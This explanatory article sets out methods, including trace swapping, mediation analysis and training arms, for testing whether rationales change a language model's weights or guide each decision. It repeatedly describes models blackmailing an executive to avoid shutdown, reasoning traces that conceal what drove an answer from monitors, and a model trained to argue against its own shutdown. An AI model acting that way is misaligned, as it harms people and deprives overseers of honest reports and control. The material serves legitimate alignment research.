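# How to test whether rationales change a language model's weights or guide its individual decisions

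## Two ways a rationale can affect what a model does

A rationale is a text that gives reasons for an action. Developers sometimes train language models on rationales as well as on examples of the behaviour they want. The rationales can then affect what a model does in two ways. Training on them may change the model itself, so that it later acts differently whether or not it writes out any reasons. Or training may teach the model to write out reasons each time it faces a choice, and those reasons then guide the choice. Both can produce the same good behaviour and the same thoughtful-looking text, so it takes experiments to tell them apart.

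### Weights, activations and written text

A language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations that predicts what comes next in a text. Its *weights* are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how those operations run. Training sets the weights, which normally stay the same while people use the model. *Fine-tuning* adjusts the weights through further training on a chosen set of texts. *Activations* are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular text, so they differ from one prompt to the next.

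The network handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each token, activations pass through a stack of layers. *The Weight of Silence* (Kshirsagar, 2026) describes how the network then turns its final activations into probabilities over the whole vocabulary and selects a single token. If another token was nearly as likely, the text doesn't show it. The model then adds the chosen token to the text and runs again on the longer version.

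Through this loop, written reasoning can affect what a model does. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, in which information flows only upward through the layers. A later token can draw on activations from earlier ones, but a result that took every layer to compute can return to the first layer only as a written token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that any sufficiently long chain of reasoning steps must pass through the text, which serves as working memory. A *reasoning trace* (also called a chain of thought) is text that a model writes before its answer or action and reads back in this way.

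In a test devised at the AI company Anthropic, a model working as an email assistant reads that an executive plans to shut it down that day and that the same executive is having an affair. Some models respond with blackmail. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) generated similar scenarios and fine-tuned a model on transcripts in which the assistant behaves well. Training reduced misbehaviour more when the assistant in the transcripts also reasoned openly about its ethics than when it mostly just did the right thing.

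Suppose a *behaviour-only model* is trained on examples of declining blackmail, and a *rationale-trained model* is trained on the same examples with the reasons included. Suppose also that the rationale-trained model blackmails less often than the behaviour-only model. One explanation is *weight-level shaping*, in which the rationales changed the weights during fine-tuning so that the model is less likely to blackmail even when it writes no reasons before deciding. The other is *per-decision mediation*, in which the model writes reasons against blackmail in the scenario it faces and declines because of what it wrote. In that case, the model might blackmail if those reasons were replaced with different text.

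The weights matter under both explanations, since a model that writes ethical reasons does so because training changed its weights. The explanations differ on whether the changed weights affect the action through the written text.

Reading a transcript does not settle whether the reasoning in it guided the model's decision. Kutasov and colleagues print a sample from a model they had trained on ethical advice. In the blackmail test, the model lists five options, rejects using the affair because that would be manipulative and unethical, and concludes that it should comply with the shutdown. This reasoning may have produced the decision, or the decision may have been settled before the model wrote the reasoning out.

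### Where the rationale stands

In the training data, a rationale can appear in a separate document, beside or after an answer, or before an answer. Its position limits how it can affect what the model does.

Rationales in training documents can at first affect a model only through its weights. Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned models on fictional stories about AIs that act well, with narration explaining the characters' reasons. Although the stories were not about blackmail, they lowered the rate of misbehaviour on blackmail tests, with no story in the prompt. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the term to an experiment in which a model was fine-tuned on documents describing an invented chatbot, Pangolin, as a German speaker, and then answered in German when prompted as Pangolin. The documents' reasons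 can also guide individual decisions if the model later reproduces them in its own reasoning trace.

For a rationale attached to an answer, the order of writing is decisive. Let *x* be the situation, *d* the decision and *r* the rationale. A model that decides first and explains afterwards generates them as

p(d, r | x) = p(d | x) · p(r | d, x),

while a model that reasons first generates them as

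p(r, d | x) = p(r | x) · p(d | r, x).

*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compares explaining before a decision with explaining after it, in models that drive cars and control robots. When the explanation comes second, the decision term p(d | x) does not contain the rationale *r*, so the rationale cannot guide the decision it explains. It can still help through training, because learning to write the explanation adjusts weights that also produce the decision. But on language-understanding tasks, *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding* (2025) found that only some training methods let a model that answers directly benefit from rationales. The successful method scored the answer and the rationale separately and worked best when it gave them equal weight.

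Rationales placed "beside the answer" are harder to classify. In the fine-tuning datasets that Kutasov and colleagues built from ethical dilemmas, the separate thinking mode was off and the reasons appeared in the visible reply. A reason that comes before the action in such a reply can steer it just as a trace can, whatever the developer calls that part of the text.

A rationale placed before the answer can affect a model in both ways at once. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) is the clearest example. OpenAI put its safety rules into the prompt, collected traces that reasoned from those rules, deleted the rules from the prompt, and fine-tuned the model on what remained. The model learned both the content of the rules and the habit of reasoning over them before each answer. Earlier methods had used written rules only to generate or grade training examples, so the model had to infer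 the standard from those examples. If a model trained with deliberative alignment behaves better, the cause could be the learned content, the habit of writing it out, or both.

### Reasoning without text

A model may use reasons that it doesn't write down, because a single pass through its layers can include several steps. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives an example in which Claude completes a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but activations associated with it appear partway through the layers. When the researchers replaced these with activations associated with "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6.

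Leading models can also make use of text that is irrelevant to the question. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, inserted fixed filler, such as a list of animals, before the answer. They tested 13 models on three synthetic tasks, and many improved, by up to 13 percentage points. The filler was identical for every question, so it carried no information about any answer. (It also shifts positions and attention inside the network, so extra computation may not be the whole explanation.)

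This allows for a third possibility, *latent reasoning*, which is intermediate computation in the activations that the model does not write as text. In the blackmail case, a concept such as honesty or coercion might become active while the model processes the emails and influence its action without appearing in the transcript. Latent reasoning resembles per-decision mediation because the model applies the reason anew to each case. In a transcript, however, it looks the same as a settled disposition, a standing tendency to decline that needs no reason at the time.

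The best evidence that a learned reason can work this way comes from the technical paper behind the spider example, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. The paper describes fine-tuning Claude Haiku 4.5 only on the ethical reflections the model should write if someone interrupted it in the middle of a task. In the tests, nobody interrupted the model and it wrote no reflections. Its average dishonesty score in a test about fabricated software bugs still fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the activation patterns for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised the score to 0.22, so nearly all of the improvement on that test depended on concepts active at the moment of decision. On a second test, of deception in professional roles, the same kind of removal undid only part of the improvement.

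By contrast, Kshirsagar's chess experiment suggests that the model's improvement came from changes to the weights and did not depend on the content of its reasoning when it chose a move. The model reasoned in vectors fed back into the network instead of in words, and reinforcement learning (training by reward) raised its share of legal moves from 48% to 61%. Replacing those vectors with noise or with one fixed vector did no measurable harm. The experiment covered only one model and one game, and the intervention replaced only the fed-back vectors, so other activations could still have carried reasoning about the board.

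### Traces that change nothing

Conversely, a model sometimes writes a full trace that has no effect on what it does. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses the term "post-hoc reasoning" for cases in which the answer is already fixed before the trace begins. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) studied models' choices about whether to call an external tool. A probe (a simple classifier trained on activations) could in some cases predict the choice before the first word of the trace. Pushing the activations towards the other choice flipped the behaviour in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the benchmark, and the trace often justified the flipped choice. A trace full of good reasons for declining blackmail could arise in the same way.

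How common this is depends on the task and the training. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found the pattern mainly on easy recall questions, and saw signs of genuine reasoning on hard multi-step ones. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied models that decide whether to intervene in a conversation. A probe applied before the trace scored 0.664, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is hardly better than the 0.631 available from the conversation's text alone. The decision became readable only near the end of the trace. For a classifier that answered directly, the probe scored 0.997 at the same early point.

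Even if a decision can be predicted from a model's activations before the trace is written, the trace might still produce the decision, because the activations might predict the decision by predicting the trace. Testing this requires changing the trace and checking whether the decision changes.

### What each possibility predicts

The relevant measure is the benefit of the rationales, meaning how much less often the rationale-trained model blackmails than the behaviour-only model. The table gives the prediction for each possibility if it alone is true.

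| What happens at the decision | Trace removed | Trace replaced with the behaviour-only model's | Activations for the learned reasons removed, no trace written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-level shaping as a settled disposition | Benefit stays | Benefit stays | Benefit stays |
| Latent reasoning from a learned reason | Benefit stays | Benefit stays | Benefit shrinks |
| Per-decision mediation | Benefit disappears | Benefit disappears | No benefit left to remove |
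| A trace that only accompanies the decision | Benefit stays | Benefit stays | Depends on what settled the decision |

The replacement can also be done in reverse, by giving the behaviour-only model the rationale-trained model's trace. Per-decision mediation predicts that the behaviour-only model will then decline more often, while the other possibilities predict no change.

Experiments that change only the text therefore cannot distinguish a settled disposition from latent reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) also notes that removing a trace removes computation as well as content, so a model may do worse simply because it has fewer steps to work with. Lin and colleagues warn that performance without a trace does not directly measure latent computation.

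Replacing a trace with a different one keeps text in its place, and the effects can be large. When Lin and colleagues gave a driving model an incorrect trace, its navigation score fell from 72.14% to 11.84%. This shows only that a trace *can* steer a decision. Training on rationales might still have helped in another way, so the table compares two models rather than one model with and without its trace. The answer is also likely to differ between tasks, since *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) found that models relied heavily on their traces in some tasks and mostly ignored them in others.

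Real cases may also combine these possibilities. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs of the email scenario. When the global-workspace paper removed activation patterns for words such as "fake" and "fictional", the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. The share of runs in which it wrote that it was in a test also fell, from 71% to 3%. Before the removal, the model's recognition of the test was present in both its activations and its text, so this experiment alone cannot show which of them restrained the model.

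### Why the answer matters

Some developers run monitors, programs that check reasoning traces for signs of misbehaviour. Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect this to work: models cannot do some tasks without written reasoning, and they tend to reason in writing even when they don't have to. If good behaviour depends on per-decision mediation, a monitor can detect whether the reasons behind it are present in the trace, but if it depends on weight-level shaping, a trace with good reasons is little evidence of why the model declined a request.

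Even a trace the model needs can leave out something important. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) examined medical diagnoses that a model had less than a 1% chance of giving without a trace. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct answers, but the traces almost never mentioned that influence. Monitoring can also succeed when the mechanism is unclear. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026), a monitor correctly distinguished changed answers from unchanged ones, although seven analyses of the model's internals failed to isolate a compact cause.

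The route also matters for how a model generalises to situations its training data did not cover. A reason applied afresh, in writing or in activations, can in principle fit new facts. For example, an objection to coercion covers a threat over unpaid taxes as well as one over an affair. A settled disposition may extend only to situations that resemble the training scenarios, though how far it extends is an empirical question. The benefit of per-decision mediation is lost, however, whenever someone switches the trace off to save time or money. For driving and robot control, where time is short, Lin and colleagues suggest using rationales to shape the model in training and letting it act before it explains. Their models did better that way than when they reasoned first, although the two orders differed in training as well as in use.

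## Calculating how much of an effect passes through the reasoning trace

If a rationale-trained model blackmails less often than a behaviour-only model, part of the improvement may pass through its reasoning trace and part may bypass it. Statisticians and epidemiologists separate such parts using causal mediation analysis. For example, they might ask how much of smoking's effect on heart attacks comes from raised blood pressure. Smoking is the treatment, heart attacks are the outcome, and blood pressure is the *mediator*, a variable that the treatment changes and that may then change the outcome.

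For language models, the treatment is the type of training, T, which equals 0 for the behaviour-only model and 1 for the rationale-trained model. The mediator is the reasoning trace, R. The outcome is the behaviour, Y, which equals 1 if the model misbehaves and 0 if it does not, so the average of Y is a misconduct rate.

### Defining the effects

Let model 0 be the behaviour-only model and model 1 the rationale-trained model, and let R0 and R1 be the traces they write in the same situation. Y(t, r) is the behaviour of model t after it reads trace r. In ordinary use each model reads its own trace, which gives Y(0, R0) and Y(1, R1). Swapping the traces gives Y(1, R0), where the rationale-trained model acts after reading the behaviour-only model's trace, and Y(0, R1), the reverse.

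| Effect | Definition (averaged over situations) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Total effect | Y(1, R1) − Y(0, R0) | How much do the rationales change behaviour overall? |
| Natural direct effect | Y(1, R0) − Y(0, R0) | How much of the change remains if the trace stays as the behaviour-only model would write it? |
| Natural indirect effect | Y(0, R1) − Y(0, R0) | How much does the behaviour-only model change if it reads the rationale-trained model's trace? |
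| Controlled direct effect | Y(1, r) − Y(0, r) | How far apart are the models when both read the same chosen trace r? |

Robins and Greenland (1992), in *Identifiability and exchangeability for direct and indirect effects*, studied how to separate the direct and indirect parts of an effect, and called the natural direct effect the "pure" direct effect. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, adopted their definition, renamed the effect "natural" and defined the natural indirect effect as in the table.

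The natural and controlled direct effects can differ sharply. Pearl imagines a drug that works only in combination with aspirin, and a patient who takes aspirin only when on the drug. The drug's natural direct effect is zero, because it is measured with aspirin held at the patient's untreated level, which is zero. If the patient takes aspirin in both conditions, the drug works, so the controlled direct effect at that dose is not zero. Similarly, suppose training on rationales teaches a language model both to write ethical reasons and to act on them. The model may do much better than the behaviour-only model after a trace full of ethical reasons, but no better after a trace with none.

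The two direct effects also suit different practical questions. A drug company that wants to remove a side effect for which patients take aspirin needs the natural direct effect, because each patient would then return to their own level of aspirin use. A doctor who prescribes the same aspirin dose to everybody needs the controlled direct effect. A developer who plans to switch off written reasoning in every model also needs the controlled direct effect, at an empty trace.

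### Running the mixed combinations

In medicine, the mixed combination Y(1, R0) is the outcome for a treated patient whose mediator has the value it would have had without treatment. This outcome is hard to measure. The only way to find out how much aspirin a treated patient would have taken if untreated is to withhold the treatment, and the patient is then no longer treated. Pearl notes that measuring the effect would require testing the same people under both conditions, which is rarely feasible. Robins and Greenland showed that even a randomised crossover trial, in which each participant receives both treatments in turn, cannot separate direct from indirect effects without special assumptions.

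Some critics therefore regard the natural direct effect as unscientific. *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (Robins and Richardson, 2010) describes a case that supports this objection. A causal model correctly predicts every experiment on the treatment, mediator and outcome but gives the wrong natural direct effect, so no such experiment could expose the error. Robins and Richardson also show that if the model includes further variables that an experimenter could set separately, the natural direct effect may equal an ordinary comparison between settings of those variables, which would give it an experimental meaning.

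For a language model, the further variables are the model that writes the trace and the model that acts on it. These are always the same model in ordinary use, but an experimenter can make them different. To obtain Y(1, R0), the experimenter gives a scenario to the behaviour-only model, lets it write its trace, and stops it before it acts. The experimenter then gives the same scenario to the rationale-trained model, inserts the saved trace in place of its own, and lets it continue to an action. Swapping the two models gives Y(0, R1).

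A model's weights do not change between runs, and it need not remember earlier runs, so the experimenter can repeat each combination as often as needed. A quantity that could not be observed in medicine is therefore one cell of a two-by-two experiment here. The experiment still has practical faults, since a model may react oddly to text it would never have written.

### Allowing for random sampling

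Language models usually choose each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities they compute. The same model can therefore write an ethical trace on one run and a calculating one on the next, so R0 and R1 are distributions of traces, not single texts. If *w* is the model that writes and *a* is the model that acts, the misconduct rate in situation *x* is

m(a, w | x) = Σ_r p_w(r | x) · P_a(Y = 1 | x, r).

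The first factor is the probability that the writing model produces trace *r*, and the second is the probability that the acting model misbehaves after reading it. The sum covers all possible traces, which are too many to list, but an experimenter can estimate it by drawing several traces for each scenario, letting the acting model continue from each one, and averaging the results over scenarios.

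This calculation also gives an *interventional* effect, a type that statisticians devised partly to avoid the difficulty with mixed combinations. *Practical challenges in mediation analysis* explains that a natural effect sets the mediator to the value a particular individual would have had, while an interventional effect draws it from the distribution for individuals with the same recorded background. The two effects can differ in people, because two patients with identical records may still differ in ways that affect both their aspirin use and their recovery.

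For a language model making a single decision, the two kinds of effect have the same average. The scenario, including any system instructions, is all of the recorded background, and the only other variation comes from the random choice of tokens. If the acting model makes its random choices independently of the writing model's, no hidden factor links the trace to the action. Pearl proved that experiments can recover the natural direct effect under this condition. Each trace must go to a run of the same scenario, because a trace about a different executive and affair would come from the wrong distribution and would also confuse the acting model.

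The equivalence is less likely to hold when a model works as an agent over many steps. Suppose the rationale-trained model writes a little, opens an email, and writes some more. Its training affects which email it opens, and the email's contents affect both the rest of its trace and its final action. Epidemiologists would call the email a mediator-outcome confounder affected by the treatment, and it prevents them from estimating natural effects in the usual way. Interventional effects can still be estimated, but the experimenter must first decide whether the email belongs to the trace, to the situation or to neither. A simple way to avoid the problem is to fix everything up to one decision and swap only the reasoning immediately before it.

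### A worked example

Suppose an experimenter runs all four combinations of the blackmail test and finds these misconduct rates, which are invented for illustration.

| Model that acts | After the behaviour-only model's trace | After the rationale-trained model's trace |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour-only | 40% | 25% |
| Rationale-trained | 15% | 5% |

The total effect is 5 − 40 = −35 percentage points. We can divide it by moving from the 40% cell to the 5% cell in two steps, in either order.

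- *Change the acting model first.* Misconduct falls from 40% to 15%, a direct effect of −25 points. Changing the trace then lowers it from 15% to 5%, an indirect effect of −10 points.
- *Change the trace first.* Misconduct falls from 40% to 25%, an indirect effect of −15 points. Changing the acting model then lowers it from 25% to 5%, a direct effect of −20 points.

Both divisions add up to −35, and neither is more correct than the other. The better trace removes 15 points of misconduct from the behaviour-only model but only 10 from the rationale-trained model, which had less misconduct left to remove. The 5-point difference is the *interaction*:

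Y(1, R1) − Y(1, R0) − Y(0, R1) + Y(0, R0) = 5 − 15 − 25 + 40 = +5.

The plus sign means the two routes overlap. The two effects measured from the 40% baseline add up to a fall of 25 + 15 = 40 points, 5 more than the actual fall. VanderWeele (2013), in *A Three-way Decomposition of a Total Effect*, proposes keeping the interaction as a separate part, which here gives −25 − 15 + 5 = −35.

Authors define "natural indirect effect" differently. Pearl's definition measures it in the untreated condition, which gives −15 in this example. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) measures it in the treated condition, which gives −10, and notes that Pearl's version and the natural direct effect do not generally add up to the total effect. Two laboratories with identical data could therefore report different shares of the improvement passing through the trace, 43% under Pearl's definition and 29%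 under the other. *Causal Mediation Analysis with Multiple Mediators* avoids the ambiguity by calling an effect "pure" when the other variable is held at its untreated value and "total" when it is held at its treated value.

The interaction is small in this example, but it can account for the entire effect. The next table compares the example with two invented extremes that have the same total effect. In one, misconduct falls only if the model has learned to heed ethical reasons and the trace contains them, as with Pearl's patient. In the other, either the trained model or the better trace is enough on its own to reduce misconduct.

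| Case | Y(0, R0) | Y(1, R0) | Y(0, R1) | Y(1, R1) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 40% | 15% | 25% | 5% | +5 |
| Both are needed | 40% | 40% | 40% | 5% | −35 |
| Either is enough | 40% | 5% | 5% | 5% | +35 |

When the improvement requires both the rationale-trained model and its trace, changing the acting model first assigns the entire improvement to the trace, and changing the trace first assigns it all to the model. An experimenter who ran only one of the mixed combinations would reach a confident conclusion without seeing that the other combination contradicts it. This case also shows that a failed transfer doesn't prove the trace is unimportant, because the rationale-trained model depends completely on a trace that does nothing for the behaviour-only model.

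The natural direct effect is the sum of the controlled direct effect and a remainder that depends on the trace. *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* describes a four-part decomposition in which the experimenter picks a fixed reference value for the mediator. Suppose the reference is an empty trace, and that without a trace the behaviour-only model misbehaves in 45% of runs and the rationale-trained model in 27%. The controlled direct effect is then −18 points. The natural direct effect was −25, so the remaining −7 points are an advantage that the rationale-trained model has only when it has an ordinary trace to read, even one written by the behaviour-only model. An experiment that only deleted the traces would miss those 7 points.

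### Reporting the result

The four misconduct rates are the most useful figures to publish, since readers can compute every other quantity from them except the controlled effect. Both divisions should accompany them. A fair summary of the example is that the direct part accounts for 20 to 25 of the 35 points and the indirect part for 10 to 15, depending on the order.

Percentages of the total effect are riskier because they make little sense when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Pearl discusses the example of a birth-control pill that may directly cause blood clots but also prevents pregnancy, which itself raises the risk of clots. The pill's total effect could be close to zero even if both effects are large. Training on rationales could produce a similar pattern if it made a model less inclined to blackmail but also taught it to write longer traces, whose reasoning sometimes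 led it to blackmail anyway.

The interaction also depends on the scale. The better trace cuts misconduct by 10 percentage points in the rationale-trained model (from 15% to 5%) and by 15 points in the behaviour-only model (from 40% to 25%). The proportional cut is larger in the rationale-trained model, at two thirds compared with three eighths. The terms "overlapping" and "reinforcing" therefore have no clear meaning unless the report names the scale. Percentage points are usually the better choice for a developer who wants to know how many incidents each route prevents.

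Estimating the interaction precisely takes much more data than estimating the total effect. With 200 independent runs in each cell, the 95% margin of error in the worked example is about ±7 points for the total effect of −35, but about ±11 points for the interaction of +5. Narrowing the interaction's margin to ±5 would take roughly 930 runs per cell. These margins cover only chance variation between runs of these two models, and retraining with a different seed might shift all four rates.

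### What the direct effect includes

The direct effect covers every influence that does not depend on a change in the written trace, which can include latent reasoning. In a swap, the rationale-trained model receives the other model's words but none of its activations. It processes the scenario and the borrowed trace with its own weights, so any latent reasoning is its own. The split between direct and indirect effects therefore does not match the split between weight-level shaping and per-decision mediation.

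The −25 points in the example could thus come from a settled disposition, latent reasoning, or a different reading of the same trace. For example, if the behaviour-only model's trace mentions in passing that the executive would be harmed, the rationale-trained model may give that remark more weight.

The latent part can be very large, as it was in Anthropic's experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5. The model was fine-tuned on ethical reflections but wrote none in the test about fabricated software bugs. A mediation analysis of such reflections would therefore count its whole improvement as direct, even though nearly all of that improvement depended on concepts active when the model made its decision.

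If all these influences push in the same direction, the direct effect is an upper limit on the contribution of a settled disposition. Dividing the direct effect further requires treating activations as mediators too. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) does this for models that reason in vectors, and *Bypassing the Rationale* (Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore, 2026) does it for the activations at each word of a written trace. In some cases, those activations had almost no specific influence on the answer, although the text looked plausible.

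The indirect effect also mixes several influences, because it captures every difference between the two models' traces, including length, tone and any stated decision. A trace might prevent blackmail because it contains a good argument, or because it ends with a promise to comply with the shutdown.

### A mediation analysis of hints

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) applied this kind of calculation to language models, with a hint in the prompt as the treatment. They were responding to a common test of whether a trace is faithful, meaning that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Researchers add a hint that favours a wrong or arbitrary answer to a multiple-choice question, and they classify the trace as unfaithful if the model switches to the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint in its trace. Zaman and Srivastava argue that such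 a trace may only be incomplete, because the hint could have changed the reasoning without being mentioned in it.

The experiments used three sets of multi-step reasoning questions and three kinds of hint. One hint said that a Stanford professor favoured an answer, another put the answer in the prompt's metadata, and the third marked answers with black squares, both in worked examples and in the question itself. The main experiments covered three models with 3 to 8 billion weights. With the professor hint, Google's gemma-3-4b-it switched to the hinted answer on 1,427 of the 2,376 questions in one set, and an automated judge found that 1,181 of those 1,427 traces did not acknowledge the hint.

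In one sample, the question is whether a coin can travel along a sea of mercury. Without a hint, the model writes that mercury is too viscous for the coin to move freely and answers no. When given the hint that a professor favours yes, the model writes that mercury flows easily, so the coin will move with it. The reasoning doesn't mention the professor, but its claim about mercury has changed to support the professor's answer.

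For the mediation analysis, Zaman and Srivastava took traces that did not mention the hint and measured the probability of the hinted answer. Let *x* be the plain question, *x_h* the question with the hint, and *c* and *c_h* the traces that the model writes for each. Their effects are

direct effect = average of p(x_h, c) − p(x, c),

indirect effect = average of p(x, c_h) − p(x, c).

The direct effect is the change in the model's answer when we add the hint to the question but keep the trace the model wrote without it. The indirect effect is the change when we leave the hint out but substitute the trace the model wrote with it. Both are measured from the question without the hint and its original trace, following Pearl's definitions, so they need not add up to the total effect.

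With the professor hint, the indirect effect was distinguishable from zero for all three smaller models on all three sets of questions. The direct effect was significantly larger than the indirect effect for gemma-3-4b-it on two sets, while the indirect effect was larger for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on two. The direct effect was generally larger with the metadata hint, which states the answer outright, and the indirect effect was generally larger with the black squares. The traces also lowered the probability of the other answers, and sometimes this indirect effect was larger than the direct one.

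Zaman and Srivastava repeated the analysis on two larger models with two of the question sets. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct again showed indirect effects. For Qwen-3-32B, a model trained to reason at length, the metadata hint produced negative indirect effects, meaning that the traces written under the hint's influence made the hinted answer less likely. A single figure for the share of the effect that passed through the trace would not have shown this.

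Other tests in the same study suggest that how much answers depend on the trace varies widely. When Zaman and Srivastava took the 1,181 gemma-3-4b-it traces that didn't acknowledge the hint and replaced each with three dots, 531 answers changed. On another set of questions, the same replacement changed none of 83 answers. The automated judge is a weak point because it caught only 31% of the acknowledgements that human readers found in a sample of 100 traces. However, the main pattern in the replacement test held when Zaman and Srivastava kept only traces that contained no words from the hint.

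The mediation result is good evidence that a trace can transmit a hint's influence without mentioning the hint, but weaker evidence that the argument in the trace transmits it. The sample traces end by stating an answer, which the model may simply repeat. If so, a trace written to justify a choice the model had already made would also produce an indirect effect. Removing the stated answers before the swap would help separate the argument's effect from the answer's.

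The study also cannot show how training on rationales works. Its treatment was a sentence or marking in the prompt, and the weights were the same in all four combinations, so its direct effect measures how the model responds to a hint in the prompt. A study of training would keep the prompt the same and change the weights. But the point about silent influence probably applies to training too. A rationale-trained model's trace might prevent blackmail without mentioning ethics, for example by never listing blackmail as an option, and an experimenter who searched traces only for ethical language would miss that effect.

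## Building the models to compare

An experimenter has to build both a behaviour-only model and a rationale-trained model before swapping traces between them. Ideally their training data differ only in the rationales, because any other difference will show up in the direct or the indirect effect and look like an effect of the rationales. Experimenters call each version of the training an *arm*, as in a medical trial, and they usually need more than two.

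### The arms and what each one rules out

| Arm | Training data | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Nothing further | The arms differ because one of them got worse |
| Behaviour-only | Scenarios and good actions | Examples of good behaviour are enough |
| Rationale-trained | The same, plus reasons | None (this is the arm under test) |
| Neutral text | The same, plus unrelated text as long as the reasons | Any extra text would help |
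| Mismatched rationale | The same, plus reasons from another scenario | Reasons help whether or not they fit the case |
| Shuffled rationale | The same, plus the reasons with their words in random order | The vocabulary helps without the argument |

The neutral-text arm can change a study's conclusion. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) ran a small-scale version of Anthropic's work, teaching a model the trivial behaviour of putting its final answer in a box. They fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on maths problems with boxed answers, then gave it other requests, such as for gift advice. The model boxed 10.3% of its answers to these requests after training on the examples alone, and 94.5% when every training response began with a sentence stating that the model always boxes its final answer.

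Stating the policy may not account for all of the difference between those two arms. De la Fuente and Conmy also trained a model with a neutral sentence in the same place, saying that the question was one of a larger set, and that model boxed 62.5% of its answers. The neutral sentence therefore produced 52 of the 84 points of improvement. Other filler sentences had smaller effects, with the lowest rate at 21.5%, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for the effect. The model may have learned to open every reply with the sentence, which then prompted the rest of the trained format. In that case the text would guide each decision without giving any reason for it.

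Another of their arms changed what the model learned from, but not what it read. Fine-tuning works by lowering the *loss*, which measures how improbable the model found the training text. An experimenter can *mask* some tokens, which leaves them in the text but stops them from counting:

loss = − Σ_t m_t · log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1)).

Here *x* is the prompt, y_t is the token at position *t*, and m_t is 1 for a token that counts and 0 for a masked one. De la Fuente and Conmy masked the boxed answers, so the model was not directly trained to produce them. It still boxed 97.4% of its answers outside maths. Inserting the policy sentence into a reply at test time also made boxing more likely, which suggests that the sentence works at least partly through its presence in the reply.

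Mismatched and shuffled rationales are not neutral, so they need care. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained small models from scratch on synthetic school maths problems whose steps a program can check. All arms used the same kind of problems with correct answers and differed only in the trace. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Training problems had at most 15 operations, and a model that always answered zero would score about 15%.

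| Trace in the training data | All problems up to 15 operations | 15 operations | 20 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 |
| Correct, first 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 |
| Correct, first 30% of sentences scrambled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 |
| From another problem | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 |
| From another problem with as many operations | 81.4 | 19.2 | 16.1 |
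| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 |

Models that learned to write another problem's trace did worse than models that wrote no trace. Comparing only correct and mismatched traces would therefore overstate how much the correct ones help, because part of the gap is harm from the mismatch. Matching the number of operations made almost no difference.

Light scrambling did no harm, although none of the resulting traces passed the checker. Most of each trace was still intact, and even the scrambled part contained the right names and numbers. A shuffled rationale about blackmail would still contain words such as "coercion" and "privacy", so an experimenter should shuffle all of it and treat any remaining benefit as an effect of vocabulary. These models had only 124 million weights, so the effects may differ in size in large models. The models also wrote their traces at test time, so the experiment compares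 the content of traces but doesn't separate the two routes.

Earlier work often varied something other than the rationales. OpenAI's 2024 study of deliberative alignment compared models that had safety data in fine-tuning only, in reinforcement learning only, in both, or in neither. The models with safety data in one stage scored between those with both and those with neither. This shows that both stages contributed, but it does not separate the effect of the reasons from that of the behaviour, because the fine-tuning examples always paired a reasoning trace with an answer.

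### What has to match

Prompts are the easiest thing to match, and the comparison may be misleading if they differ. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) studies emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave more widely. It pairs almost every harmful dataset with a control that has the same prompts, subject and format but different completions. The exception is the secure-code control, which has its own prompts. One model fine-tuned on that control shifted by 0.275 on the study's measure of behaviour, while no other control shifted by more than 0.090. One outlier is weak evidence, but unmatched prompts could produce such a result.

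The final actions in the two training sets should match too. If the assistant declines blackmail and alerts a manager in the rationale transcripts but only declines in the behaviour-only transcripts, the two sets teach different behaviour. The safest method is to write the transcripts with reasons first and then delete the reasons to make the behaviour-only set. This is simple when the reasons are in a separate trace, but harder when they run through the whole reply.

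De la Fuente and Conmy met this problem when they trained a model to argue against its own shutdown. In the full version, the replies explained why the model's continued operation mattered to it. The "stripped" version left out this personal stake but still recommended keeping the model running, citing practical losses such as unfinished work. The full version produced the stronger behaviour in 36 test scenarios. They point out that this compares one set of reasons with another, so the effect of having any reasons at all could be larger.

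Rationales make each training example longer, so a rationale-trained model and a behaviour-only model can't be matched on both examples and tokens. Suppose an action takes 50 tokens and its rationale takes 450. With equal numbers of examples, the rationale-trained model trains on ten times as much text, while equalising the tokens gives the behaviour-only model ten times as many scenarios. An experimenter can run both versions, or use a neutral-text arm, which matches the rationale arm in both examples and tokens.

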